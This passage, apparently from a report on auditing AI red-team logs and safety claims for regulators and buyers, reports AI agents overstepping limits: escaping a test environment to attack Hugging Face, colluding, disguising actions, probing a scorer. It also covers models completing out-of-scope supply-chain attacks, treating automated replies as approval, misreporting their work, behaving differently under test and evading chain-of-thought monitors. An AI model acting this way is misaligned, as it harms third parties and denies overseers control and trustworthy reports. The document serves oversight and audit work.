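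Re-scoring applies a new judge or scoring rule to the stored answers, so it takes little work and any change in the result must come from the scoring. In one audit, changing the rule for extracting answers moved a typical affected model's score by only 1.3 percentage points, but it moved one model's score by 79.7 points. An auditor who checks only one model could easily miss such a case.

In re-generation, the auditor sends the stored attacks to the system again to check whether the log describes the system they have access to. The answers will vary. If the auditor repeats the insurer's test and breaks 15 of the 100 goals instead of 12, chance can easily explain the difference. Chance can't explain a result of 30, so the version, settings or log must be wrong. The auditor has to run the attacks again before the supplier retires the model.

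The auditor's own software can fail too. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined their own attempt to check five safety benchmarks on two small models. Their program altered test questions and measured whether the scores changed. On two benchmarks, one alteration went into a field that the scoring code never read, so the model always received the original question. While fixing this, they introduced another fault that set some measured changes to exactly zero. Neither fault was visible in the final numbers.

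This is a single case study, but an auditor who replays attacks could make the same mistake. If the attack text never reaches the model, the replay will show no successful attacks. Replaying a few of the attacks on an old version that is vulnerable to them should reveal the problem.

#### Reading a sample of transcripts

Reading raw transcripts lets the auditor check verdicts without rerunning anything. If the insurer's staff choose the transcripts, they can leave out embarrassing ones. If the auditor instead picks suspicious transcripts by hand, the PCAOB does not allow the auditor to project the results to the whole log. Projection requires a sample meant to represent the whole log, such as a random one.

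Suppose the auditor draws 60 of the insurer's 970 blocked attempts at random and finds no errors. At 95 per cent confidence, the 970 could still include about 45 successful attacks wrongly logged as blocked, which would raise the attack success rate from 3 to 7.5 per cent.

The auditor can learn much more from 60 transcripts by choosing them with the field that shows which layer acted. Filters stopped 910 of the 970 attempts, so the tester should have received no answer to those. The model itself refused the other 60, so only they could contain a disclosure that the judge missed, and the auditor can read them all. A separate test should confirm that the filters withheld everything they flagged.

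### Test runs in secure hardware

Some processors contain a trusted execution environment, a shielded area that even the machine's operator cannot read or alter. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses such an environment to run safety tests when the developer and the auditor do not trust each other.

The shielded area starts from a publicly known software image, and the chip signs a statement of what it has loaded. After checking the signature, the developer sends the encrypted model, and the auditor does the same with the test code and questions. The software runs the test and publishes a signed statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model, code and questions. A second shielded area then serves the model to users only if the model's hash matches that of the tested model.

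This would make it very hard to alter the result or quietly deploy a different model, and it would keep the model secret from the auditor and the questions secret from the developer. But a signed run can still use a bad judge or the wrong settings. Attestation also covers only what the software measures, so a test of the insurer's assistant would have to include its system prompt and filters in the measurement. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a similar setup for grant applications, with the prompt and scoring rubric included in the signed measurement.

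The prototype was far from ready for large commercial models. Schnabl and colleagues tested a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 cost of running the ordinary version on a graphics processor. They expect suitable graphics processors to reduce the extra cost to about fivefold. Everyone involved must still trust the company that makes the hardware.

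### The search of 141,006 runs

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations.

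The runs were hacking exercises in an environment built by Irregular, a testing company. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left the connection open, and neither company knew. A log that recorded "no internet access" would have been wrong, and a hash chain would have preserved the error. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the intrusions either.

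Anthropic found evidence of all three incidents in the transcripts within a day of starting its review on 23 July, so keeping the raw transcripts was essential. The earliest incident dated from April, but for months nobody had read the transcripts with this question in mind.

Random sampling would have been as impractical here as for rare attacks in live traffic. Anthropic would have had to read about 55,000 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one of the six. A targeted search was the only practical option, but Anthropic later disclosed that its automated search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff noticed them in August while collecting files for METR, an outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident, which dated from January.

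Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is fairly good evidence that these records contain no others of that severity, but a transcript can mislead an AI reviewer. Anthropic found that one set of its monitors would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

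Anthropic also revised its explanation. It first said that Claude attacked real targets because Claude believed they were part of the exercise. It now considers Claude's reasoning biased towards that conclusion and admits relying too heavily on what Claude said it believed. An auditor should treat a model's account of its own motives like an answer from company staff, useful but not enough on its own. METR's agreement gives it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who may share confidential information, so it will be able to check more than Anthropic's published account.

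#### A right to look back

According to a commentary in SC Media, a testing firm that discovers a fault months after a test should be able to tell each customer whether the fault affected that customer's runs.

Under the proposal, the firm would keep a dated record of each run, with the version of the test environment, its actual network access, the permitted targets, and the configuration of the model and safeguards. It would notify customers of any serious fault in infrastructure their tests had used, even if it found the fault during someone else's test. Customers could also have the firm check their past runs against the faulty configuration.

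Public accounts of the incidents show why a list of the configuration used in each run matters. According to SC Media, Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to one issue in one test scenario, but Anthropic describes three different scenarios. The two companies may use "scenario" differently. PCAOB requires auditors to resolve inconsistencies of this kind, which would be easy with such a list.

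The insurer could negotiate these terms at little cost before its next test. It should also specify how long the firm must keep the records, because the right is worthless once the firm deletes them.

### What audit guidance asks for

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* in June 2026. Under these guidelines, auditors should confirm that developers run red-team exercises regularly, document the findings fully and use them to improve input and output controls. Auditors should also verify that developers retest repaired models, using attacks where appropriate, and that independent auditors have confirmed earlier repairs.

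Under the guidelines, auditors should also get a full inventory of the models developed or changed during the period before they choose a sample. They should compare this inventory with training logs and deployment systems to confirm that it is complete, then check that each sampled model underwent adversarial testing before release. Auditors could similarly check that the red-team log includes every test run by comparing it with the supplier's request records.

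But these items mostly show that testing took place and led to changes. They don't cover how often the judge errs or whether the testers can find a known weakness. A developer that hired weak testers and carefully documented their few findings could still satisfy these items. An auditor should also ask for the counts and error rates in a template like Kaur's.

*Certified Compliant, Demonstrably Vulnerable* (Singh, 2026) argues for testing how AI systems behave. The article, published in the journal of ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, describes a hypothetical assistant that has all the necessary certificates and passes a security review. Weeks later, an employee gets it to reveal its entire system prompt in casual conversation. The article is one practitioner's argument and not an ISACA standard, but its example illustrates how little an auditor can learn about an assistant's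 behaviour from a certificate.

### Who pays the auditor

All these procedures depend on an auditor who is willing to report bad results. Andrew Freedman, who heads the non-profit Fathom, wants governments to set safety standards and license private organisations to verify them. Developers could choose to take part, and those certified by a licensed verifier would get some protection from liability. A verifier that failed to ensure the standards were met could lose its licence. Freedman argues that this would separate technical facts from political decisions.

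Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* adds that evaluation must be continuous, because a system that passed last month may behave differently today. This is a good reason to give verifiers a lasting role and stable access, whoever pays them.

In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl compares the plan with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans and could go to a more obliging competitor if an analyst refused to give the top rating. The agencies had government certification, but the penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened their survival. Scholl expects AI developers to choose verifiers for speed and low cost in the same way.

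The comparison with accounting firms is convincing about the danger of letting developers choose their own verifiers. The threat of losing a licence might deter some verifiers from being lenient, but Scholl notes that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few would remain. Assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from seeking out lenient ones, but Scholl objects that it would also remove the competition meant to improve testing methods. A regulator might preserve some of that competition by assigning more work to verifiers that find more deliberately planted weaknesses.

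Evaluators who take no fee can also depend on developers. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that METR doesn't take payment from AI companies, apart from free use of their products. But METR has disclosed that this free use and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with those companies. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with AI company employees. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the consultancy Adelard, considers such ties hard to avoid, since people with the necessary expertise have usually met.

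Accenture's conflict is more commercial. NPR reports that Accenture's evaluators will have employee-like access at Anthropic, but that Accenture already works with a different part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. The access could make the evaluations much better informed than an ordinary outside test. But a harsh report might put that other work at risk, and the companies' press releases did not address this.

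Developers also control how much time evaluators get. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra and received four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, says the companies "have all the bargaining power" and wants laws that require outside evaluation and specify how much.

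Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading developers pay into a common fund for assessments. This would make evaluators less dependent on any single client for income, but it wouldn't give SecureBio more days or deeper access. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) found an audit gap in AI rules in all seven of their main cases, because outside verifiers could not get enough access to check every claim. Their coding involves judgement, but SecureBio's experience suggests that even ordinary testing time can be scarce.

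SecureBio disclosed the short testing period and reduced its scope to match. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider how restrictions on a third party's evidence affect its reliability. They can do this only if the evaluator reports the restrictions, so the insurer's auditor should ask any outside tester how much time and access it had, and who could have stopped it from publishing.

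## Safety questions that block rates do not answer

A block rate describes what happens when someone attacks a system. Suppose the insurer's assistant can close claims as well as answer questions about them. A customer asks it to tidy up her file, and it closes a claim while she is still waiting for the payment. The adversarial log has no entry for this mistake because she wasn't attacking the system and no safeguard was triggered. Several of the most alarming AI incidents of 2026 also involved no jailbreak.

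### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI runs hacking exercises to measure its models' capabilities, and it switches off the production filters so that they don't hide what the models can do. In July 2026 it gave one such exercise, ExploitGym, to agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but most ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Each agent had to break into a practice target through one specified flaw, without internet access.

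According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents began reaching the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day.

No one had asked the agents to do any of this. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, trace it to tasks that could not be solved. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. Agents given such tasks looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 of them found one another on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out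 how the exercise's automated scorer worked. They acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope.

Within hours, the agents had also worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, but they wrongly expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them for how they got it. OpenAI used no such check, so they could have got a perfect score without attacking anyone.

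A perfect block rate for these models would have shown that they and their filters stopped every hostile user in the test. The July incident involved no hostile user, and the filters were off. OpenAI maintains that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. This is plausible, because a guardrail can check an agent's actions regardless of who or what prompted them, but a test with jailbreak prompts would not establish it. Running the July transcripts through the guardrails would be a better test, since it would show when they first react.

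Other records did contain warnings, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several and failed to act on others. On 8 May an agent with an impossible spreadsheet task tried to get around its network restrictions, and by 26 May other agents had succeeded. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI contained the July intrusion 73 days after the first attempt on 8 May. For this kind of failure, the time from the first sign to an effective response is a more useful measure than a block rate.

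The independent investigation also has limits. OpenAI chose the dates in scope, and the investigators had six days on its premises. Many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were millions of words long, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. Sol was one of the two models in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues cannot rule out that it misled them. About 7 per cent of the transcripts also contain actions that the agents had disguised, apparently as small trials. The broad sequence of events is well supported, since OpenAI's report describes the same intrusion, but the account of the agents' motives is less certain.

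UK AISI had a smaller case later that month. In 10 of 122 test runs, agents took a total of 19 actions beyond the limits of the test. One of those runs involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other nine presumably involved Claude Mythos 5. That would be 21 per cent of Mythos 5's 43 runs, compared with 3 per cent of Sol's 35. But a single agent took most of the actions in one sustained line of activity, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often either model oversteps.

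### GPT-6 Astra in simulated attacks

UK AISI then tested for this behaviour deliberately. It gave OpenAI's models a security test inside a simulation, with the cyber classifiers off, and counted how often they completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the test's scope. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people's systems depend on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none.

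The smallest number of runs per model that fits both percentages is 48, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. If that is the true number, chance would produce a gap this large less than 1 per cent of the time. The gap between Sol and GPT-5.5 could easily be due to chance.

AISI also tried clearer instructions, which listed the local systems the model could attack and ruled out everything else. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets, so unclear instructions explain only part of the result. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. The insurer should therefore not count an approval step as a safeguard unless a person reviews the requests and can refuse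 them.

Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI found Astra substantially more resistant to jailbreaks than Sol. A buyer who compared only jailbreak results would therefore have ranked Astra above Sol, the reverse of their order in AISI's simulation. Even a perfect block rate would have shown only that hostile users could not get Astra to attack, and in the simulation it attacked without a hostile user.

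OpenAI's safety overview reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall in its alignment tests. This seems to contradict AISI, but both results can be right, because average behaviour across many situations can improve while behaviour in one of them, such as long security tasks, gets worse. The July intrusion began in tasks of this kind. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

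AISI considers information from earlier incidents valuable for designing such tests. It adds that finding failures no previous model has shown is still an unsolved problem.

### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

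Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the same model had become better at finishing difficult work, with less "model laziness" (stopping before a task is complete), but that it sometimes turned to outside tools even when this could be unsafe. Jain said it was hard to balance pushing through obstacles with staying within limits.

These failures concerned ordinary users' everyday tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra could have blocked every jailbreak and still told a customer that it had done something it hadn't. OpenAI has not published failure rates, so outsiders can't tell how much worse the model was. But a company has little reason to invent a defect that stops it launching a model, and the decision shows that testing a model's outward behaviour can find such problems before release.

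TRT Haber's Turkish news report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* covers a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released with stricter safeguards against high-risk cybersecurity requests. Those safeguards restrict what users can get from the model, but they are not evidence that it stays within its task.

The insurer could test its own assistant for this without any attack prompts. It might give the assistant 200 routine jobs, including 50 that are impossible to complete with its permissions, and count the runs where it exceeds those permissions or reports work it did not do. The impossible jobs matter most because jobs like these triggered the July agents' behavior.

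### When a model suspects a test

All of these tests assume that a model behaves the same whether or not it suspects it is being tested. According to NPR, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has written that developers are losing the ability to evaluate how models behave when the models believe nobody is watching.

Suppose the insurer's assistant oversteps in 5 per cent of real jobs but never when it suspects a test, and that it suspects a test in 80 per cent of test runs. The testers will measure

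(1 − 0.8) × 5% = 1%

which is a fifth of what customers will experience. If the assistant recognises every test, the measured rate will be zero however many runs the testers add. Jailbreak tests could suffer more from this than tests of ordinary work, because a standard attack prompt looks like nothing a customer would write.

A model that suspects it is in a simulation may also behave worse, attacking more freely because it expects no real harm. Anthropic first gave roughly this explanation for what happened in its own misconfigured evaluations. AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation of the Astra results, so the 29.2 per cent figure could be too high or too low as a forecast for real systems.

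Testers can search a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, for suspicion that it is being tested, and compare the runs that mention a test with those that don't. This works only while the written reasoning is a fairly accurate guide to what the model is doing. In July it was quite accurate. The agents that aimed to alter the record of their actions showed no sign of trying to alter their reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too.

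Astra's chain of thought may be harder to monitor than that of earlier models. OpenAI found that Astra has become better at controlling what appears there and that Astra-class models could evade monitoring under adversarial conditions. So far the evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so it shows that the model can do this but not that it tends to. OpenAI has seen no sign of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text. Even so, a clean chain of thought is less reassuring than it was for earlier models.

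### Open models without their safeguards

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. In the insurer's larger test, the input filter stopped 900 of 1,000 attempts. If the assistant used an open-weight model, an attacker could run a copy without the input or output filter, and there would be no account to suspend.

Only the model's trained refusals would be left, and people with the weights can weaken those too, as Angell and colleagues did. Seth and Sankarapu warn that the techniques for auditing how a model refuses could also help someone find and disable the parts of the model that produce refusals.

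A perfect block rate for an open model therefore shows that attacks fail against the version its developer tested. This is useful to the insurer, whose customers can reach the model only through the insurer's assistant. It provides little evidence about misuse by someone who runs a modified copy. To assess that risk, testers need to remove the safeguards themselves and measure what the model can do, much as OpenAI and AISI did when they switched off the classifiers. They need to do this before release because the developer can't recall downloaded copies.

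### Whether outward tests can show an absence

The cases so far are failures that somebody observed. Regulators would also like to know that a model has no dangerous tendency that nobody has observed yet. In their position paper of May 2026, Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioural tests, including red teaming, can't establish this. Their argument has three premises:

1. Rules on AI increasingly call for evidence that a model lacks certain hidden properties, such as a concealed objective.
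2. A model that has such a property but hides it during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had it.
3. A record that would be the same in both cases can't show which of them is true.

It follows that no behavioural test can verify the absence, however well the testers do their work.

The third premise is sound. In Kaur's terms, a test provides zero bits of evidence if a safe and an unsafe system pass it equally often.

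Behavioural tests provide no evidence against a hidden objective only if the model conceals it perfectly. Suppose a model reveals its hidden objective in 1 per cent of tests. Its chance of getting through 500 independent tests unnoticed is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 per cent, so a clean record would be strong evidence against such an objective. If the model reveals it once in 100,000 tests, the chance is 99.5 per cent and a clean record is almost no evidence. Nobody knows the rate for a hidden objective that has not been found. Behavioural tests therefore provide an unknown amount of evidence that a model has no hidden objective, which is a serious problem for anyone who has to certify the result.

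Alex Mallen of Redwood Research draws a more hopeful conclusion from existing evaluations, telling NPR that there is "pretty strong evidence" that current models don't game their tasks for the sake of a very long-term goal. The July transcripts mostly support him, since the agents were trying to pass an exercise. But some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, so their aims were already somewhat wider than a single task.

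The first premise is the easiest to dispute, because a law can require less than its readers assume. Seth and Sankarapu separate what satisfies a law from what an outsider can verify. California's SB-53 covers catastrophic risks but relies on disclosure, so a developer can comply by publishing documents, without proving that anything is absent. An earlier bill that mandated outside safety determinations had failed. Seth and Sankarapu also checked only 4 of the 21 rules and frameworks in their inventory against the primary legal text.

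#### The audit gap and fragile assurance

Seth and Sankarapu measure the audit gap by comparing the access that a rule's accepted evidence requires with the access that independent evaluators routinely get. Their scale has five levels: observing behaviour, reading documents, partial access to a model's internals, full access, and access embedded in the state. A rule is green if evaluators already have the access its evidence requires, amber if a special access arrangement could close the gap, and red if the necessary access isn't in use at scale.

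Of the paper's seven main cases, only Singapore's AI Verify is partly green. California's law is red, and the rest are amber. The grades depend on judgement more than the definition suggests. In the summary table, the EU and California rules have the same presumed access, but the EU rules are graded amber and California's red. A diagram in the paper places California's catastrophic-risk claims further up the scale, which would explain the difference.

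Fragile assurance is their term for a safety claim that an independent party can't reproducibly check under comparable conditions, or that rests on the wrong kind of evidence. A fragile claim may still be true. UK AISI could not verify the final safeguards on GPT-5.5, so any claim about them was fragile in the first way. If the insurer cited its 970 blocked attempts as evidence that the assistant never oversteps when nobody is attacking it, that claim would be fragile in the second way.

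Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrow claims that break down into testable parts, such as limits on bias or robustness to specified attacks. They also accept that these tests can prove a model has a capability when the model demonstrates it. The insurer can support the claim that "the assistant refuses at least 98 per cent of requests like these" with enough prompts and a good judge. Most of what a block rate properly measures is a narrow claim of this kind, so Seth and Sankarapu object to what people infer from red-team logs, not to keeping the logs.

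### Safety cases

One reply is that nobody should rely on a single kind of evidence. A safety case can combine several kinds in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. The aviation and medical device industries have long used such arguments. An AI developer's safety case could include jailbreak results, tests of what the model can do, limits on its permissions, monitoring, and a plan for shutting it down.

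Seth and Sankarapu answer that aircraft fail in comparatively well-understood ways, under conditions limited by physics, and that AI has no comparable boundary. They are right that adding more behavioural tests won't reveal a property that all of them miss. But a safety case doesn't always need to show that the property is absent. If the insurer's assistant can read only the logged-in customer's file, it can't disclose anyone else's address, whatever its hidden objectives.

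Researchers call this approach AI control, and it aims to limit the damage even if the model is misaligned. Seth and Sankarapu see it as complementing their own proposal, because control works only if the restrictions hold, whereas an inspection of the model would apply wherever the model runs. Control may be most of what the insurer needs, since its assistant has a small, fixed job. It is harder to apply to an agent that has broad access and can work for days.

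The July intrusion shows why such a case has to prove that its layers of protection fail independently. OpenAI had isolated its agents, restricted their network access and installed monitoring. These layers were nominally separate, but the same internal software service supplied the agents with packages, carried their messages and gave them a way out to the internet. If three layers each fail 10 per cent of the time, independently of one another, all three fail together once in 1,000 times. If a shared weakness defeats all three 2 per cent of the time, they fail together at least once in 50 times. One lesson in OpenAI's report is that controls for prevention, detection and mitigation must be independent of one another.

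A safety case can justify more than a block rate can, provided its author tests the connections between its parts. Readers can look for any single failure that would undermine several pieces of evidence at once.

### Looking inside the model

Seth and Sankarapu propose three kinds of evidence from mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity to predict, for example, whether an answer is deceptive. Activation patching changes the activity in one component to see whether the model's behaviour changes. The third kind compares the model before and after safety training.

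Some results are promising. In one study, probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers in realistic scenarios while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. That is impressive for an experiment in which deception is common, but in a deployed model that seldom deceives, most alarms would be false, just as most blocks in live traffic are false refusals.

Other results are discouraging. Models can pack many features into the same neurons, so a single neuron often has no clear meaning. Sparse autoencoders, a leading method for separating these features, have done worse than simple probes in several studies. Probes, in turn, share a weakness with scripted test suites, because they learn from examples of deception that researchers already have and may miss other kinds.

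Seth and Sankarapu say the strongest objection to their plan is that it might replace one fragile assurance with another that looks more scientific. They respond by requiring all three kinds of evidence to agree, with minimum scores set in advance by someone other than the developer. A verifier would reproduce the results in secure hardware and publish them even if the attempt failed. Agreement would provide some evidence, but less than three independent confirmations would if all the methods rely on the same examples.

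A more basic limitation of the plan is that every claim in the pilot must be one the verifier can decide with test cases, such as "the model reliably refuses detailed help with biological weapons". The plan's proponents already accept behavioural evidence for narrow claims close to this kind. The pilot could reveal whether a refusal has a stable internal basis, which would be new, but it would not show that a model has no hidden objective.

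Probes and limited patching are feasible only for models of up to about 70 billion parameters. Seth and Sankarapu describe full patching on models of 405 billion parameters or more as an aspiration, partly because secure hardware can't yet host them at a reasonable cost. They therefore propose a voluntary trial rather than a legal requirement. If the methods aren't reproducible, they would have governments ask developers to prove narrower claims.

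## What regulators, executives and customers can conclude

So far, the main laws in the European Union and the United States require AI developers to test their most powerful models or to publish how they assess and manage the risks. None of these laws requires proof that a model has no hidden dangers or sets a minimum block rate.

### What regulators can ask for

| Law or code | Status | Main records on testing |
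|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 and Annex XI | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Documented adversarial tests; evaluation results, criteria and metrics |
| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | A voluntary way to comply with the Act | All relevant evaluation results, with scoring methods and sample transcripts |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A published safety framework; summaries of risk assessments and their results |
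| New York, RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Much the same as in California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | In force from January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Much the same, plus an independent auditor's annual report |

These rules cover developers of the largest general-purpose models. The insurer builds its assistant on another company's model, so the rules would not normally apply to the insurer, but they may apply to its supplier.

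#### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. *Annex XI* lists what the documentation must contain, including evaluation results, criteria and metrics and, where applicable, a detailed description of any red teaming. The annex doesn't prescribe a unit for attack success, so a provider could report it by attempt, by goal or by hours of expert work.

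Signatories to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice, promise safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", for example against jailbreaking, but the chapter sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently". Each provider defines its own measurable tiers of risk and adds a safety margin in case someone gets around its safeguards. It must then justify to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, why the remaining risk is acceptable. A provider that follows neither the code nor a European standard must show the Commission another adequate way to comply with the EU AI Act.

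For each model, signatories send the AI Office a report containing all evaluation results relevant to the model's systemic risks. The report describes how the provider scored the tests and compares the risk with and without safeguards. It includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

Five transcripts are enough to see what an evaluation looks like, but too few to check its judge. If the judge were wrong about 10 per cent of transcripts, a random sample of five would include an error only 41 per cent of the time, and a 95 per cent chance of finding one would require 29. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample, and should whenever a provider's case for release depends on a low attack success rate.

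The chapter also requires rigorous evaluations that match the skills of likely attackers. It suggests large samples and significance tests as ways to show rigour, but requires neither. It describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, five times as long as SecureBio had for Astra. Providers must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after a model enters the market.

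According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can now request information, obtain access to models and have them recalled. Providers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. Access matters most for judging a block rate, because it lets the Commission run its own attacks. But this takes skilled staff, and the chairs who led the chapter's drafting wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

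The Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, are separate and start later. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Many web pages still give the old date of August 2026.

#### California and New York

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier with First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). Its main duties are in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they set danger thresholds, apply safeguards and use third parties to assess whether those safeguards work. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their assessments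 of catastrophic risk, the results and how much outside evaluators were involved.

A summary could state that "safeguards blocked 99 per cent of attacks" without giving the number of attempts or the judge's error rates, because the law requires neither. Redactions to protect trade secrets or security can remove further detail. A regulator can therefore check that a developer published something on each required topic, but can't use the published percentages to rank developers.

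New York's legislature replaced the original RAISE Act with a version close to California's law. The governor signed it on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Some summaries still seem to describe the repealed version. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) states that New York's law defines catastrophic risk as requiring harm to 100 people and covers only models with computing costs above $100 million. But the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets the harm threshold at more than 50 people, as in California, and defines covered models by the amount of computing alone.

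All three state laws also require developers to report critical safety incidents, within 72 hours in Illinois and New York and within 15 days in California. A successful jailbreak alone is not a critical safety incident. In Illinois and New York, the term covers certain events that cause death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their developer to get around its controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

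Even the July intrusion into Hugging Face might not have met that definition. There were no reports of injuries, and lawyers could argue about whether the agents' disguised actions were the kind of deception the definition covers. The EU code is broader because it requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved.

#### The Illinois audit

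Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. California and New York have no equivalent duty, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor's report must cover:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's main section, with an explanation of any material deviation
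- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry them out
- the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed
- the people involved, their conflicts of interest and the lead auditor's signature

The developer must keep the full report for as long as the model is deployed and for five years afterward, and must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. The retention rule doesn't cover the logs behind the report. A developer could delete those logs after a year, and anyone who doubted the auditor's conclusions in 2032 would have nothing to check them against. A regulator that wants to reopen old cases should ask developers to keep the logs for as long as the report.

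The auditor must have access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. An auditor who wants a second judge to score the transcripts may therefore have to have them scored there. The Act doesn't expressly mention access to the model itself, so the audit gap could remain for an auditor who wants to rerun attacks.

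#### Compliance is not the same as safety

The Illinois auditor assesses whether a developer follows the law and its own framework, not whether its model is safe. Suppose developer A promises in its framework to run 500 scripted prompts before each release, and does so. Developer B promises five independent expert campaigns with a positive control but completes only four. The auditor would find that A kept its promise and would probably report a deviation at B, although B has far better evidence about its safeguards.

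This also gives developers a reason to promise little, because Illinois can fine them for breaking their own framework. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer must have annual revenue above $500 million to count as large under the law, so the first fine would be at most 0.2 per cent of revenue.

A compliance audit can still reveal tests that a developer promised but never ran, or findings that never reached anyone who could delay a release. It may also examine the block rate itself. The section of the Act that the audit covers bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor has good reason to compare a published block rate with the log.

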